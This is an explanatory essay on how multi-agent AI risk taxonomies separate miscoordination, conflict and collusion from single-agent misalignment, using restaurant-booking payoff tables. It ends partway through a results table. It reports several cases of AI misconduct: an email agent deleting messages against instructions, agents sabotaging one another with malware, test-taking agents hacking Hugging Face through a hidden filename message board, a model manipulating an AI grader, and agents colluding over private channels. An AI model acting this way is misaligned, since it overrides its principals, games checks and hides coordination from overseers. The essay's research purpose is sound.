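# How Multi-Agent AI Risk Taxonomies Separate Miscoordination, Conflict and Collusion from Single-Agent Misalignment

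## What do these reports classify, and in what terms?

A multi-agent AI risk taxonomy classifies the ways several AI systems can cause harm by interacting with one another. The central taxonomy comes from cooperative AI, a research field that studies how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They set aside whether a single system does what its user wants, which is the main question in most AI safety research.

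One of their examples is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Suppose Ana and Ben, who are strangers, each have such an assistant and want to eat out on Saturday. Each assistant holds as many tables as it can, and the town soon looks fully booked. Ana can't get the place she wanted because Ben's assistant is holding the last table, and Ben has the same trouble with Ana's. Both assistants have served their users faithfully, but both users would have been happier if each assistant had booked a single table.

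By contrast, a single agent can disobey its user with no other agent involved. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest deletions from her email but take no action without her approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), which quotes Yue's posts, the agent started deleting messages anyway and continued when she told it to stop, so she had to run to the computer to halt it.

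### Agents, principals and developers

The vocabulary for both cases comes from economics, where a *principal* delegates work to an *agent*. The standard worry, as *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) restates it, is that an agent will put in less effort when the principal cannot observe it. With AI, the problem arises instead because people find it hard to convey everything they want, and because an AI system picks up goals from several places, some of which contradict each other.

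In writing on AI, an agent is an AI system that acts with some autonomy towards an objective, and its principal is the person, group or organisation it acts for. Hammond and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, though they acknowledge that the line between an "AI agent" and an "AI system" is not always clear.

The *developer*, the organisation that builds the underlying model, is often not the principal. Because software is cheap to copy, a company can spread the cost of training one model over millions of running instances, each of which may work for a different customer. Ana's and Ben's assistants could well be two instances of the same model, with one developer and two principals who want different things. A company that runs its own agents for its own purposes is both developer and principal. In practice, the principal's role can also be divided.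 *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user as parties that may all have a claim on one agent's behaviour, and whose interests may conflict.

An *objective* is what an agent is trying to bring about. Machine-learning researchers often use the word to mean an objective function, which *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) defines as the mathematical specification of what a system is meant to optimise or achieve. The instructions at the start of a task also shape the objective of an assistant built on a language model, so two instances of the same model can have different objectives. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of two instances of Claude, Anthropic's model, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book it to Copenhagen. It is hard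 to tell in advance whether they would cooperate, since both might settle for any flight or each might fight for its own itinerary.

*Single-agent misalignment* means that an agent pursues something other than what its principal wants, whether or not other agents are present. Hammond and colleagues adopt this narrow sense of misalignment, while noting that some writers call a system aligned only if its conduct is good or beneficial more generally.

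Ana's assistant is aligned in the narrow sense, assuming she would not be ashamed to learn that she had crowded out strangers. If she would be, her assistant has misjudged what she wants, and the restaurant case starts to resemble Yue's. The same bookings can count as a failure between agents or as a failure of one agent, depending on how fully we describe what the user wanted.

### Three kinds of game

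The taxonomy borrows its main divisions from game theory, where a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. A player's payoff is higher for outcomes that player ranks higher. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) arranges games along a line from pure common interest, through mixed motives, to pure conflicting interest. Variations on the restaurant case can illustrate all three. In the invented payoffs below, the first number in each cell is Ana's and the second is Ben's. Each assistant faithfully pursues its user's payoff.

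In a **common-interest game**, all players rank the outcomes identically. Suppose Ana and Ben want to eat together and do not care where. Their assistants must each book a table at one of two restaurants, North or South, with no time to confer.

| | Ben's assistant books North | Ben's assistant books South |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's assistant books North** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana's assistant books South** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

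Two assistants that rank the outcomes identically can still fail to coordinate, since one may pick North while the other picks South. Identical rankings also require more than identically worded goals. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents who both want a prize only one of them can win have symmetric objectives rather than identical ones. If Ana's and Ben's assistants are both told to "get the last table at North", the words match, but one assistant is trying to seat Ana and the other is trying to seat Ben.

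In a **mixed-motive game** the players' objectives overlap but differ. The opening case, with Ana and Ben as strangers, is of this kind.

| | Ben's assistant books one table | Ben's assistant holds many |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's assistant books one table** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ana's assistant holds many** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben's assistant books one table, Ana gets 4 when hers holds many and 3 when hers also books one. If Ben's assistant holds many, Ana gets 2 when hers does the same and 1 otherwise. Holding many is therefore better for Ana whatever Ben's assistant does. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so both assistants hold many tables and each user gets 2. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither assistant can improve on it by changing its choice alone. Both users would prefer the outcome where each assistant books one table and each user gets 3, but making either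 assistant more faithful to its own user would not produce that outcome.

In a **constant-sum game**, one side's gain is always the other side's loss. The example of the two restaurants becomes such a game if Ana is a celebrity who hopes to dine in peace and Ben is a photographer who hopes to photograph her while she eats.

| | Ben's assistant books North | Ben's assistant books South |
|---|---|---|
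| **Ana's assistant books North** | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |
| **Ana's assistant books South** | 4, 0 | 0, 4 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to 4, so the two agents have nothing to gain by working together. The available actions are the same as in the common-interest table, but the different objectives make it a different kind of game.

An outcome is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other available outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. A group that ends up off the frontier has wasted an opportunity. In the mixed-motive table, only 2, 2 is off the frontier, because 3, 3 is better for both players. The outcomes 4, 1 and 1, 4 are on it, since any move away from 4, 1 leaves Ana worse off and any move away from 1, 4 leaves Ben worse off. An outcome can therefore be on the frontier without being fair. In the photographer's game every outcome is on the frontier, so none is mutually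 wasteful. In the game between friends, the frontier consists of the two outcomes worth 3, 3.

Constant-sum games are less common than their prominence suggests. Dafoe and colleagues cite a catalogue of the 144 distinct patterns of ranked payoffs in two-player games with two actions each, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives at least two of the players a reason to team up. The option of a payment can also create a shared interest between two opponents, unless their interests are perfectly opposed. AI research nevertheless developed largely around chess, Go and two-player poker, which are constant-sum. In a rough keyword count, Dafoe and colleagues found that work on conflicting-interest situations received around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, compared with 2% in economics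 papers and 4% in other multi-agent research.

Most encounters between agents that serve different people will probably be mixed-motive. Hammond and colleagues reason that agents well aligned with their users will reproduce the mix of cooperation and competition that already exists among those users. *Worse Together* (2026) gives everyday examples: researchers sharing a budget of computing time, developers contributing to one code repository, and personal assistants arranging a group booking. In each case the users share a goal but have different preferences, so agents that serve them well will also reproduce their disagreements.

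### Control and cooperation

An AI assistant can fail in its dealings with its own user or with another user's assistant. Dafoe and colleagues drew this distinction in 2020 to separate their proposed field, cooperative AI, from alignment research. They described alignment as a "vertical" coordination problem, in which a clear principal's wishes take priority over the machine's. They saw cooperative AI as centered on "horizontal" coordination, in which several principals' preferences all count. The field largely takes the agents' basic preferences as given and studies what they can achieve together. Its central problems are therefore bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment, which Dafoe and colleagues thought alignment research gave too little weight.

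These reports include single-agent alignment in the same classification as an edge case, because a person and a machine are also two players, and they have a pure common interest when alignment succeeds.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) formalizes this picture mathematically. In a delegation game, each principal hands all decisions to one agent, and every outcome has a payoff û<sub>i</sub> for principal *i* and a payoff u<sub>i</sub> for that principal's agent. *Control*, the vertical relation, concerns whether an agent acts in line with û<sub>i</sub>. *Cooperation*, the horizontal relation, concerns whether the agents work well with each other. The paper divides each relation into alignment, which concerns preferences, and capabilities, which concern competence at satisfying them. *Individual alignment* is how closely an agent's preferences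 match its principal's, from 0 for exactly opposite to 1 for identical. *Collective alignment* is how closely the players' preferences match one another's.

A failure of control is therefore broader than single-agent misalignment, because an agent may have the right aim and lack the competence to carry it out. Yue's runaway agent may be an instance. SmarterArticles suggests that the rule about waiting for approval dropped out while the agent was squeezing an unusually large inbox into its working memory. That would be a lapse of capability at least as much as a wayward goal. (Dafoe and colleagues also use "control" more narrowly, for methods of keeping human preferences dominant when alignment has not succeeded.)

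Dafoe and colleagues (2020) call a problem horizontal when it involves several principals, whereas Sourbut and colleagues (2024) call it horizontal when it concerns a relation among agents. The two usages coincide in a delegation game, because every agent has its own principal. They differ when a company sets ten agents to work on one project. The agents can interfere with each other's work, but the 2020 wording does not make this a horizontal problem because there is only one principal. Hammond and colleagues follow the later usage, and regard a single principal with several agents as perhaps the most likely way for common-interest games to arise in practice.

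Control and cooperation can also fail together. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three instances of one Claude model, initially unaware of one another, were each assigned to migrate the same Python program to a different programming language. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that the agents tried to shut one another down and in some cases resorted to sabotage with self-replicating malware. The incompatible instructions created a cooperation problem, but the use of malware also raises a question of control because it is not a normal way to migrate a program.

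### Who wrote the 2025 report, and why

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that supports research on the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI, with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures. It was incorporated on 30 June 2021, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document* page. Its trustees include Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, who co-wrote the 2020 paper.

Researchers at the foundation organised the 2025 report after discussions in 2023 with members of what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Its 44 authors come from universities, non-profit groups and companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The lead author, Lewis Hammond, is the foundation's research director and also co-wrote the paper on delegation games. Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson worked on both the 2020 paper and the 2025 report, which helps explain the continuity in vocabulary.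 Authorship of the report does not imply agreement with every claim, and different people led the parts on miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

The case for a taxonomy was that hardly anyone was studying these risks systematically. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, wrote in its announcement of 19 February 2025, *New Report*, that most research and policy discussion focused on single agents and less advanced technologies. Hammond and colleagues give two reasons for this focus. Groups of advanced agents were still rare or confined to tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses, and the unsolved problem of making even one advanced system safe took up attention. Meanwhile, developers were testing systems in isolation even though those systems would soon interact.

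Hammond and colleagues classify both failure modes and risk factors. *Failure modes* are kinds of bad outcome, defined by the agents' objectives and by whether cooperation is wanted. *Risk factors* are seven conditions that make such outcomes more likely, ranging from private information to weaknesses in security. One risk factor can contribute to several failure modes. For example, private information may cause agents with the same goal to miscoordinate, or push agents with competing goals into conflict. The report excludes risks that would arise in essentially the same way with a single system, so it does not cover single-agent alignment.

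Developers have been slow to test for multi-agent risks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) says they still evaluate honesty and the refusal of harmful requests by testing one agent with one user. In August 2026 Anderson, a research strategist at the foundation, looked for multi-agent tests in system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5, Anderson found only one, a simulated vending-machine business in which agents compete.

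## How does the Cooperative AI Foundation's report decide that a risk is multi-agent?

Hammond and colleagues first leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with only one AI system. They then sort the remaining failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how closely the agents' objectives agree. Risks that come from agents' weaknesses rather than their aims fall under the seven risk factors.

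### The single-system test

Summer Yue's email agent acted alone, so the risk is clearly outside the report's scope. In a footnote, Hammond and colleagues exclude the whole problem of alignment for the same reason.

The footnote excludes more than the test does. The test removes misalignment that would look much the same in an agent working alone, but it does not obviously remove misalignment that appears only when agents interact. Hammond and colleagues later acknowledge such cases when they warn that an agent trained in isolation may perform worse once other learning agents change its surroundings. They also classify agents working together towards something people do not want as collusion. The report therefore still covers some alignment problems under other names, provided a second agent is part of the cause.

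The report's introduction defines multi-agent risks more loosely, as risks that emerge among several agents, are much more challenging among them, or are qualitatively different. Thephrase "much more challenging" makes this definition looser, because a risk can be far harder to handle with many agents and still arise in the same way with one.

Whether the restaurant case is in scope depends on which wording is used. Suppose Ana is the only person in town with an AI assistant. It holds a table at every restaurant, and nobody else can book one for Saturday. A single AI system has caused the harm, so the risk is out of scope under the stricter wording. If everyone in town has such an assistant, the restaurants can no longer solve the problem by refusing one customer. The problem has become much more challenging, so it is in scope under the looser wording.

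A defender of the stricter wording could instead describe the risk as faithful assistants leaving their own users worse off, as when Ana and Ben each get 2 but could both have had 3. One assistant can't produce that result, since Ana does very well when hers is the only one holding tables. Described this way, the risk counts as multi-agent under either wording. The classification therefore depends on what we take the risk to be, and Hammond and colleagues give no rule for deciding that.

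In practice the report follows the looser wording. Its security section covers personalised scam messages, for example, which one AI system can write unaided. It includes them mostly because using multiple agents can increase the existing risk. Large numbers of agents can reach more people, a target may trust several seemingly independent agents more than a single agent, and a campaign divided among specialised agents is harder to detect.

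The classification of an incident from 2026 may depend on which wording is used. According to Anderson, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers. They communicated through a hidden message board made of filenames, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. Anderson thinks the agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. An agent can cheat on a test alone, so under the stricter wording the incident looks more like single-agent misalignment. But the agents also used attack methods that others had posted, and Anderson suggests that some agents might have failed without them, which is enough for the incident to count as multi-agent under the looser wording.

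### Sorting by objectives and by whether people want cooperation

People sometimes want agents to cooperate, as in a team game, and sometimes want them to compete, as in a market or in adversarial training, where one AI system attacks another to expose its weaknesses. Hammond and colleagues combine this distinction with the three kinds of game to make a grid.

| Agents' objectives | People want cooperation | People do not want cooperation |
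|---|---|---|
| **Identical** | Miscoordination | Collusion |
| **Overlapping** | Conflict | Collusion |
| **Opposed** | (empty) | Collusion |

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to act together to achieve it, as when the two friends' assistants book different restaurants.
- **Conflict:** agents with overlapping goals miss an outcome that would have been better for all of them, as when the two strangers' assistants both hoard tables.
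- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when people want them not to, as when rival restaurants' pricing agents keep dinner expensive.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which describes a simulated society of AI agents, summarises this taxonomy as organised by the agents' objectives. That is accurate for miscoordination and conflict, but collusion can occur in any row, so it can't be identified from objectives alone. Even agents in a constant-sum game can collude if there are at least three of them. For example, two poker players can secretly share their cards to beat a third, even though the total money on the table is fixed.

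To identify collusion, we need to know what people outside the game want, and they may disagree. The restaurant owners would be pleased with their pricing agents, but the diners would not. Hammond and colleagues write about what "we want" without saying whose wishes count, though they side with consumers in their market examples.

The report leaves one cell empty, for cases where people want cooperation from agents whose objectives are completely opposed. Agents in a constant-sum game, such as the photographer's, cannot all gain by cooperating.

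This argument works as long as only the agents' own payoffs matter. Suppose Ana's assistant reserves tables all over town to hide where she will eat, and Ben's does the same so that he can follow her. The restaurants would like the two assistants to agree to stop. If neither user minds the extra bookings, the game between the assistants is still constant-sum, and the grid has no category for the restaurants' problem.

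The gap is probably small, because a minor change to the situation would make it a mixed-motive game. If each booking carried a small fee, both users would save money by agreeing to a truce, and failing to agree would count as conflict.

### Failure modes and risk factors

The grid is meant for agents that competently pursue their objectives. Hammond and colleagues observe that many multi-agent risks come from incompetence or vulnerability instead, and discuss these under the risk factors. For example, an attacker may be able to exploit a security hole whatever the agents' objectives are and whether or not anyone wants them to cooperate.

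The seven factors, which the Cooperative AI Foundation also lists in its announcement, are as follows:

- **Information asymmetries:** some agents know things that others do not.
- **Network effects:** a small change in the agents or their connections can dramatically change how the whole system behaves.
- **Selection pressures:** competition and repeated training can favour agents with undesirable traits.
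- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents adapt to one another and create dangerous feedback loops.
- **Commitment and trust:** agents can't rely on one another's promises, or they use binding commitments for harmful purposes such as threats.
- **Emergent agency:** a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- **Multi-agent security:** connecting agents creates new methods of attack and new targets.

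The factors therefore explain how miscoordination, conflict and collusion come about, and they also cover harms that are none of the three. Hammond and colleagues classify their 13 case studies in a table that shows both roles. Six of the cases appear below.

| Case | Failure mode | Risk factors |
|---|---|---|
| Driving agents trained on two countries' rules | Miscoordination | Information asymmetries; selection pressures |
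| Language models sharing a natural resource | Conflict | Selection pressures; commitment and trust |
| Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations | Collusion | Selection pressures; emergent agency |
| The 2010 Flash Crash in US financial markets | None | Network effects; destabilising dynamics |
| Two models combined to get around safeguards | None | Emergent agency; multi-agent security |
| A model that manipulates an AI grader | None | Multi-agent security |

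German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude. They classify the outcome as collusion and link it to selection pressures and emergent agency.

Of the 13 cases, eight have exactly one failure mode and five have none, but all have at least one risk factor. The single-system test determines whether a harm counts as multi-agent, so a harm can qualify without being miscoordination, conflict or collusion.

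In the case of the two combined models, for example, an attacker divided a harmful programming task between Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful requests, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker model with its safeguards disabled. Each model alone produced the vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. The risk passes the single-system test because neither model could do much damage alone. The attacker combined the models' work, and neither model needed to know that the other existed, so it makes little sense to ask whether their objectives were the same. For the same reason, the risk doesn't clearly count as collusion, though one could argue that it does because the developers did not want this combination.

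The AI grader is a more doubtful inclusion. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways of manipulating language models, and told it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When the expected scorer was another language model, Llama tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and got a score of 1,000 on a scale that stopped at 10. It never tried this when the expected scorer was human.

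Hammond and colleagues presumably include this case because the manipulation requires an AI to manipulate. Otherwise, it looks like ordinary single-agent misalignment, because one model was supposed to write good reviews and cheated to get a high score. If an AI grader is enough to make a risk multi-agent, much of the alignment research that the footnote excludes could count as multi-agent too, because developers often use AI systems to grade and supervise other AI systems.

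The distinction between agents' aims and their weaknesses is also imprecise. Miscoordination is largely a failure of competence, since agents with identical objectives have no reason to work against each other. Hammond and colleagues expect it to decline as AI systems become better at communicating and reasoning about others. They think conflict and collusion could get worse as systems become more capable, because in those cases the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want.

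An Anthropic experiment, which *Guardrails Between Agents* cites in its discussion of the taxonomy, shows a failure with both multi-agent and single-agent features. Groups of Claude agents had to solve a problem in which some of the necessary facts were known to only one member. The groups often failed to use those facts, and their accuracy ranged from 17% to about 85% depending on the model. If all the agents wanted the right answer, this was miscoordination. It also involved an information asymmetry, and the wide gap between models suggests that competence mattered a great deal.

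Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the risk factors are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. They describe a conflict that begins because one side has private information, escalates as the agents react to each other, and continues because neither side trusts the other enough to settle. It would be artificial to attribute this conflict to only one of the three factors. The Cooperative AI Foundation also left the list of failure modes open, writing in its announcement that the risk factors can lead to these three "among others".

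### Changes since 2025

The taxonomy has not changed. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the report as its first technical report, and by September 2026 it had announced no revised edition on its blog. *Guardrails Between Agents*, published in November 2026, still relies on the 2025 version.

The foundation has, however, narrowed the research it wants to support. In June 2026 it launched a $10 million funding call with partners including Google DeepMind and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. The call concentrates on agents that different principals deploy on shared digital infrastructure, although the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* acknowledges that in most cases today a single principal runs the whole team of agents.

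*Out-of-Scope Topics*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of work it will not fund, excludes single-agent safety, as the 2025 report did. It also excludes solutions that depend on one principal controlling all the agents, because nobody has that control when the agents belong to different people. Under the 2025 test, a company whose ten agents interfered with one another would have a multi-agent problem, whoever owned the agents. Under the 2026 call, a researcher who proposed solving that problem with a better central supervisor would not get funding. This decision about how to spend money does not overturn the earlier definition, but it makes the number of principals matter as well as the number of agents.

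The call also excludes defences against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that tricks an agent into following the outsider's instructions. The Cooperative AI Foundation classes these defences as single-agent safety. But Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which contains the full research agenda, invites work on attacks that spread from one agent to another. A malicious web page that fools Ana's assistant is therefore out of scope, though a message that her assistant then passes on to Ben's could be in scope.

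Miscoordination has become less prominent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's summary of the 2025 report for applicants lists collusion and conflict alongside three of the risk factors and does not mention miscoordination. The research agenda mentions it once, as something researchers might reduce by choosing what information to give each agent. The change of scope probably explains this. Agents are most likely to have identical objectives when they share a principal, so a programme about agents with different principals will mostly deal with conflict and collusion.

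The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* has the same emphasis. It announced a governance memo in September 2026, based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The memo covers systems that different actors develop and operate, recommends tests for conflict, collusion and adversarial influence, and identifies a need for shared terminology. Writing for the foundation a week earlier, Anderson kept all three original terms (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and warned developers who train agents to work together against treating collusion as the only danger.

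## Which of the three failures need agents with different objectives?

Conflict requires agents with different objectives, while miscoordination in its strict form requires agents with the same objective. Collusion can happen in both cases, which makes it the hardest of the three to separate from single-agent misalignment.

### Miscoordination

Hammond and colleagues define miscoordination as a failure of agents that have "a mutual and clear objective" but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. The agents rank all outcomes identically, and they miscoordinate to the extent that they fall short of the outcome they all rank highest.

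In the game where two friends' assistants must book the same restaurant without conferring, the best outcome is worth 3 to each friend. If each assistant picks North or South at random, they match half the time, so miscoordination reduces each friend's expected payoff to 1.5. A single message would restore the full 3. If Ana's assistant announces that it is booking North, Ben's can believe the announcement and do the same, because neither assistant could gain by lying.

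When two agents compete for the same thing, such as the last table in town, no outcome is best for both, because each wants a different person to get it. If Ana's assistant announces that it is taking the table, Ben's has no reason to step aside and may try to book faster.

People rarely share objectives as completely as the definition requires. As Hammond and colleagues point out, two teammates may both want to win the match while each hopes to score the winning point. Designers can more easily give several AI agents exactly the same goal, but the agents may still pursue it in incompatible ways. In a two-player constant-sum game, a designer can train an agent without knowing its opponent, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. Agents with a common interest have no such guarantee. For example, driving on the left or on the right is safe only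 if everyone drives on the same side.

Hammond and colleagues illustrated this with two copies of GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's. They fine-tuned one copy on the US practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A third model, GPT-4 Vision, described road scenes to both, and each then chose an action. The fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, typically by leaving the emergency vehicle without a clear path, while models without the fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40.

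The experiment shows that a shared goal is not enough to ensure coordination, but the high failure rate is unsurprising because the researchers chose conventions that clash. The two models also may not have had the same goal. If fine-tuning taught one to move right and the other to move left, rather than teaching both to clear a path, their objectives were different.

Later work strengthens this doubt. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a simulated workplace and told them all to maximise the group's revenue. Each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents lost nothing by sending information and kept their own copies. A simple program that requested everything it needed, answered every request and submitted finished work at once completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Agents running on OpenAI's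 o3 completed 34, or 17% of that number, while agents running on the weaker o3-mini completed 50%.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% of the best possible result when software answered all the requests, but 15% when software made all the requests and o3 answered them. The model could evidently do the work, but it did not reliably share what it knew. Agents that ignore the group's goal are misaligned with their principal. Under the strict definition they are not miscoordinating, even if the principal gave them identical instructions. The group's poor total would not show which of the two failures had occurred.

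There is also no sharp boundary between miscoordination and conflict when agents' objectives are nearly identical. For example, Ana might slightly prefer to eat at North and Ben at South, though both would much rather eat together than alone.

| | Ben's assistant books North | Ben's assistant books South |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's assistant books North** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana's assistant books South** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

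If the assistants book different restaurants because they cannot confer, the cause is the same as before, but the game is now mixed-motive and the outcome is off the Pareto frontier, which fits the definition of conflict. Hammond and colleagues allow for such cases by extending miscoordination to agents with approximately the same objectives. For example, two self-driving cars have much more to lose from a crash than either could gain by getting slightly ahead. The paper does not specify how similar the objectives must be, so the boundary between miscoordination and conflict is a matter of degree. But the game between the friends who have no preference shows that miscoordination does not require different objectives.

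### Conflict

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that lies off the Pareto frontier. This covers wars and lawsuits, but also overfished lakes and governments that compete to weaken their laws. They acknowledge that other writers use the word more narrowly, but they chose it over "cooperation failure" because that phrase could also describe failures among agents with the same objective.

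The restaurant game between strangers is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. Here are its four outcomes again, with the two users' payoffs added together.

| Ana's assistant | Ben's assistant | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books one table | Books one table | 3 | 3 | 6 |
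| Books one table | Holds many | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Holds many | Books one table | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Holds many | Holds many | 2 | 2 | 4 |

When each assistant serves its own user perfectly, both hold many tables. Suppose instead that both try to maximise the two users' total. Each assistant then does better by booking one table whatever the other does, because this raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other books one and from 4 to 5 if the other holds many. Both therefore book one table, and each user gets 3. The users and the available actions have not changed, but the conflict has disappeared because the assistants now have the same objective, so conflict does need different objectives.

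Agents with different objectives can still avoid conflict. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. Hammond and colleagues report that in GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution, even the most advanced of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

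This definition of conflict is broader than the everyday one because it doesn't require hostility. Ana and Ben may never learn of each other's existence. It is also narrower because it excludes every outcome on the frontier. It therefore leaves out the photographer's pursuit of the celebrity, and the case where Ana's assistant grabs most of the tables while Ben's books only one, even if Ben is furious.

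### Collusion between competitors

Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Collusion usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, often in breach of a law or rule. Their definition drops some of these conditions because it may make little sense to ask whether a simple trading algorithm intended to collude, and because current law may not cover everything AI systems do together.

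Markets are the standard example. Suppose North and South have different owners, each with an agent that sets prices. The invented payoffs below are listed in the order North's owner, South's owner, diners.

| | South charges less | South charges more |
|---|---|---|
| **North charges less** | 2, 2, 6 | 4, 1, 4 |
| **North charges more** | 1, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 1 |

The owners' payoffs are the same as those of the two strangers, with high prices in place of modest bookings. Each owner gains by undercutting the other, but both do better if neither undercuts than if both do. We hoped the strangers' agents would reach 3, 3, but diners are worse off if the owners' agents reach it, because they pay the high prices. The same strategic choice can therefore count as conflict in one setting and as healthy competition in another, depending on how it affects people outside the game.

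This kind of collusion needs agents whose objectives differ but overlap. If one company owned both restaurants, the pricing agents would share an objective and have no competition to suppress. If the owners' interests were completely opposed, the agents would have nothing to gain from a deal.

Research on human cartels supports this. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists conditions that help collusion last, such as having few firms, repeated dealings between them, and the ability to observe one another's behaviour and punish cheats. Cartels need this monitoring and punishment because every member is tempted to undercut the rest. North's owner, for example, could get 4 instead of 3 by breaking the agreement.

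### Collusion among agents that share interests

The 2025 definition also covers collusion outside markets. Hammond and colleagues write that collusion may arise among agents with complementary interests when some kinds of cooperation are undesirable, and they call such agents "jointly misaligned". They are particularly concerned about safety methods that rely on AI systems not cooperating, such as having one system oversee another.

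Suppose a developer assigns one agent to write code and another to review it. The developer wants code that works, but training has led both agents to value approvals instead. Each agent gets a payoff of 3 if the reviewer approves the code and 0 otherwise. This is a common-interest game with an easy solution: the reviewer approves everything.

The two agents coordinate perfectly, so this is not miscoordination. But each is misaligned with its principal, so the problem that Hammond and colleagues excluded from their report reappears as a form of collusion.

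The clause readmits single-agent misalignment only when the person who objects is the agents' own principal. Suppose several agents have the same principal and the same objective. If that objective is exactly what the principal wants, the principal will welcome whatever they competently achieve together. If the principal objects to the result, either the agents made a mistake or their shared objective was wrong, and in the second case each agent is misaligned. But someone else may object. If a company wants to mislead a regulator and its agents work together to do so, the regulator does not want their cooperation, yet every agent is aligned with its principal in the narrow sense.

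A defender of the taxonomy could reply that the harm appears only when both agents are present, so it passes the single-system test. If a strict human reviewed the code instead, an agent that valued approvals would have to write good code to get them, and a test of that agent alone might find nothing wrong. This is a good reason to test agents together, but it does not make the two categories mutually exclusive, because the harm still comes from what each agent is trying to achieve.

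### Measuring collusion inside a team

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the most direct attempt to measure this kind of collusion, supports the same conclusion. The researchers studied teams of language-model agents that were supposed to share a goal. The teams allocated software jobs, transferred hospital patients or scheduled meetings. The agents exchanged messages for several rounds before each made the decisions under its control. Every combination of decisions had a known score, so the researchers could calculate how much a group of agents had lowered the team's score.

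A *coalition* here is a group of at least two agents that coordinate their choices. Nakamura and colleagues count it as collusive if

F(x*) − F(x<sub>S</sub>, x<sub>−S</sub>) ≥ Δ

where F is the score that the designer wants the team to maximise, x* is the set of decisions the team makes in normal operation, x<sub>S</sub> is the coalition's decisions and x<sub>−S</sub> is everyone else's. In other words, the coalition must lower the intended score by at least some chosen amount, Δ.

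They also write a coalition member's objective as (1 − λ)F + λH, where F is the team's goal and H is the coalition's hidden objective. An agent with λ = 0 cares only about the team's goal, and an agent with λ = 1 ignores it. At any value above 0, the agent is at least partly pursuing something the designer did not ask for. In this model, a colluding coalition is a set of individually misaligned agents whose hidden objectives happen to match.

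The score alone cannot identify collusion, because two loyal but clumsy agents could also lower it. Nakamura and colleagues therefore add two measures. One is whether coalition members do better than their teammates, judged by how much reward each agent missed by not choosing differently. For the other, GPT-5.4 reads the messages for signs of collusion and gives a rating from 0 to 5.

In the main experiment, two agents had a private channel and their instructions were unchanged. Their results were compared with those of teams that could talk only in public, and the test was repeated on 19 models. In a second version, the pair was told to maximise its own combined reward.

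| Change after adding a private channel | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pair gained an advantage over teammates | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion rating rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

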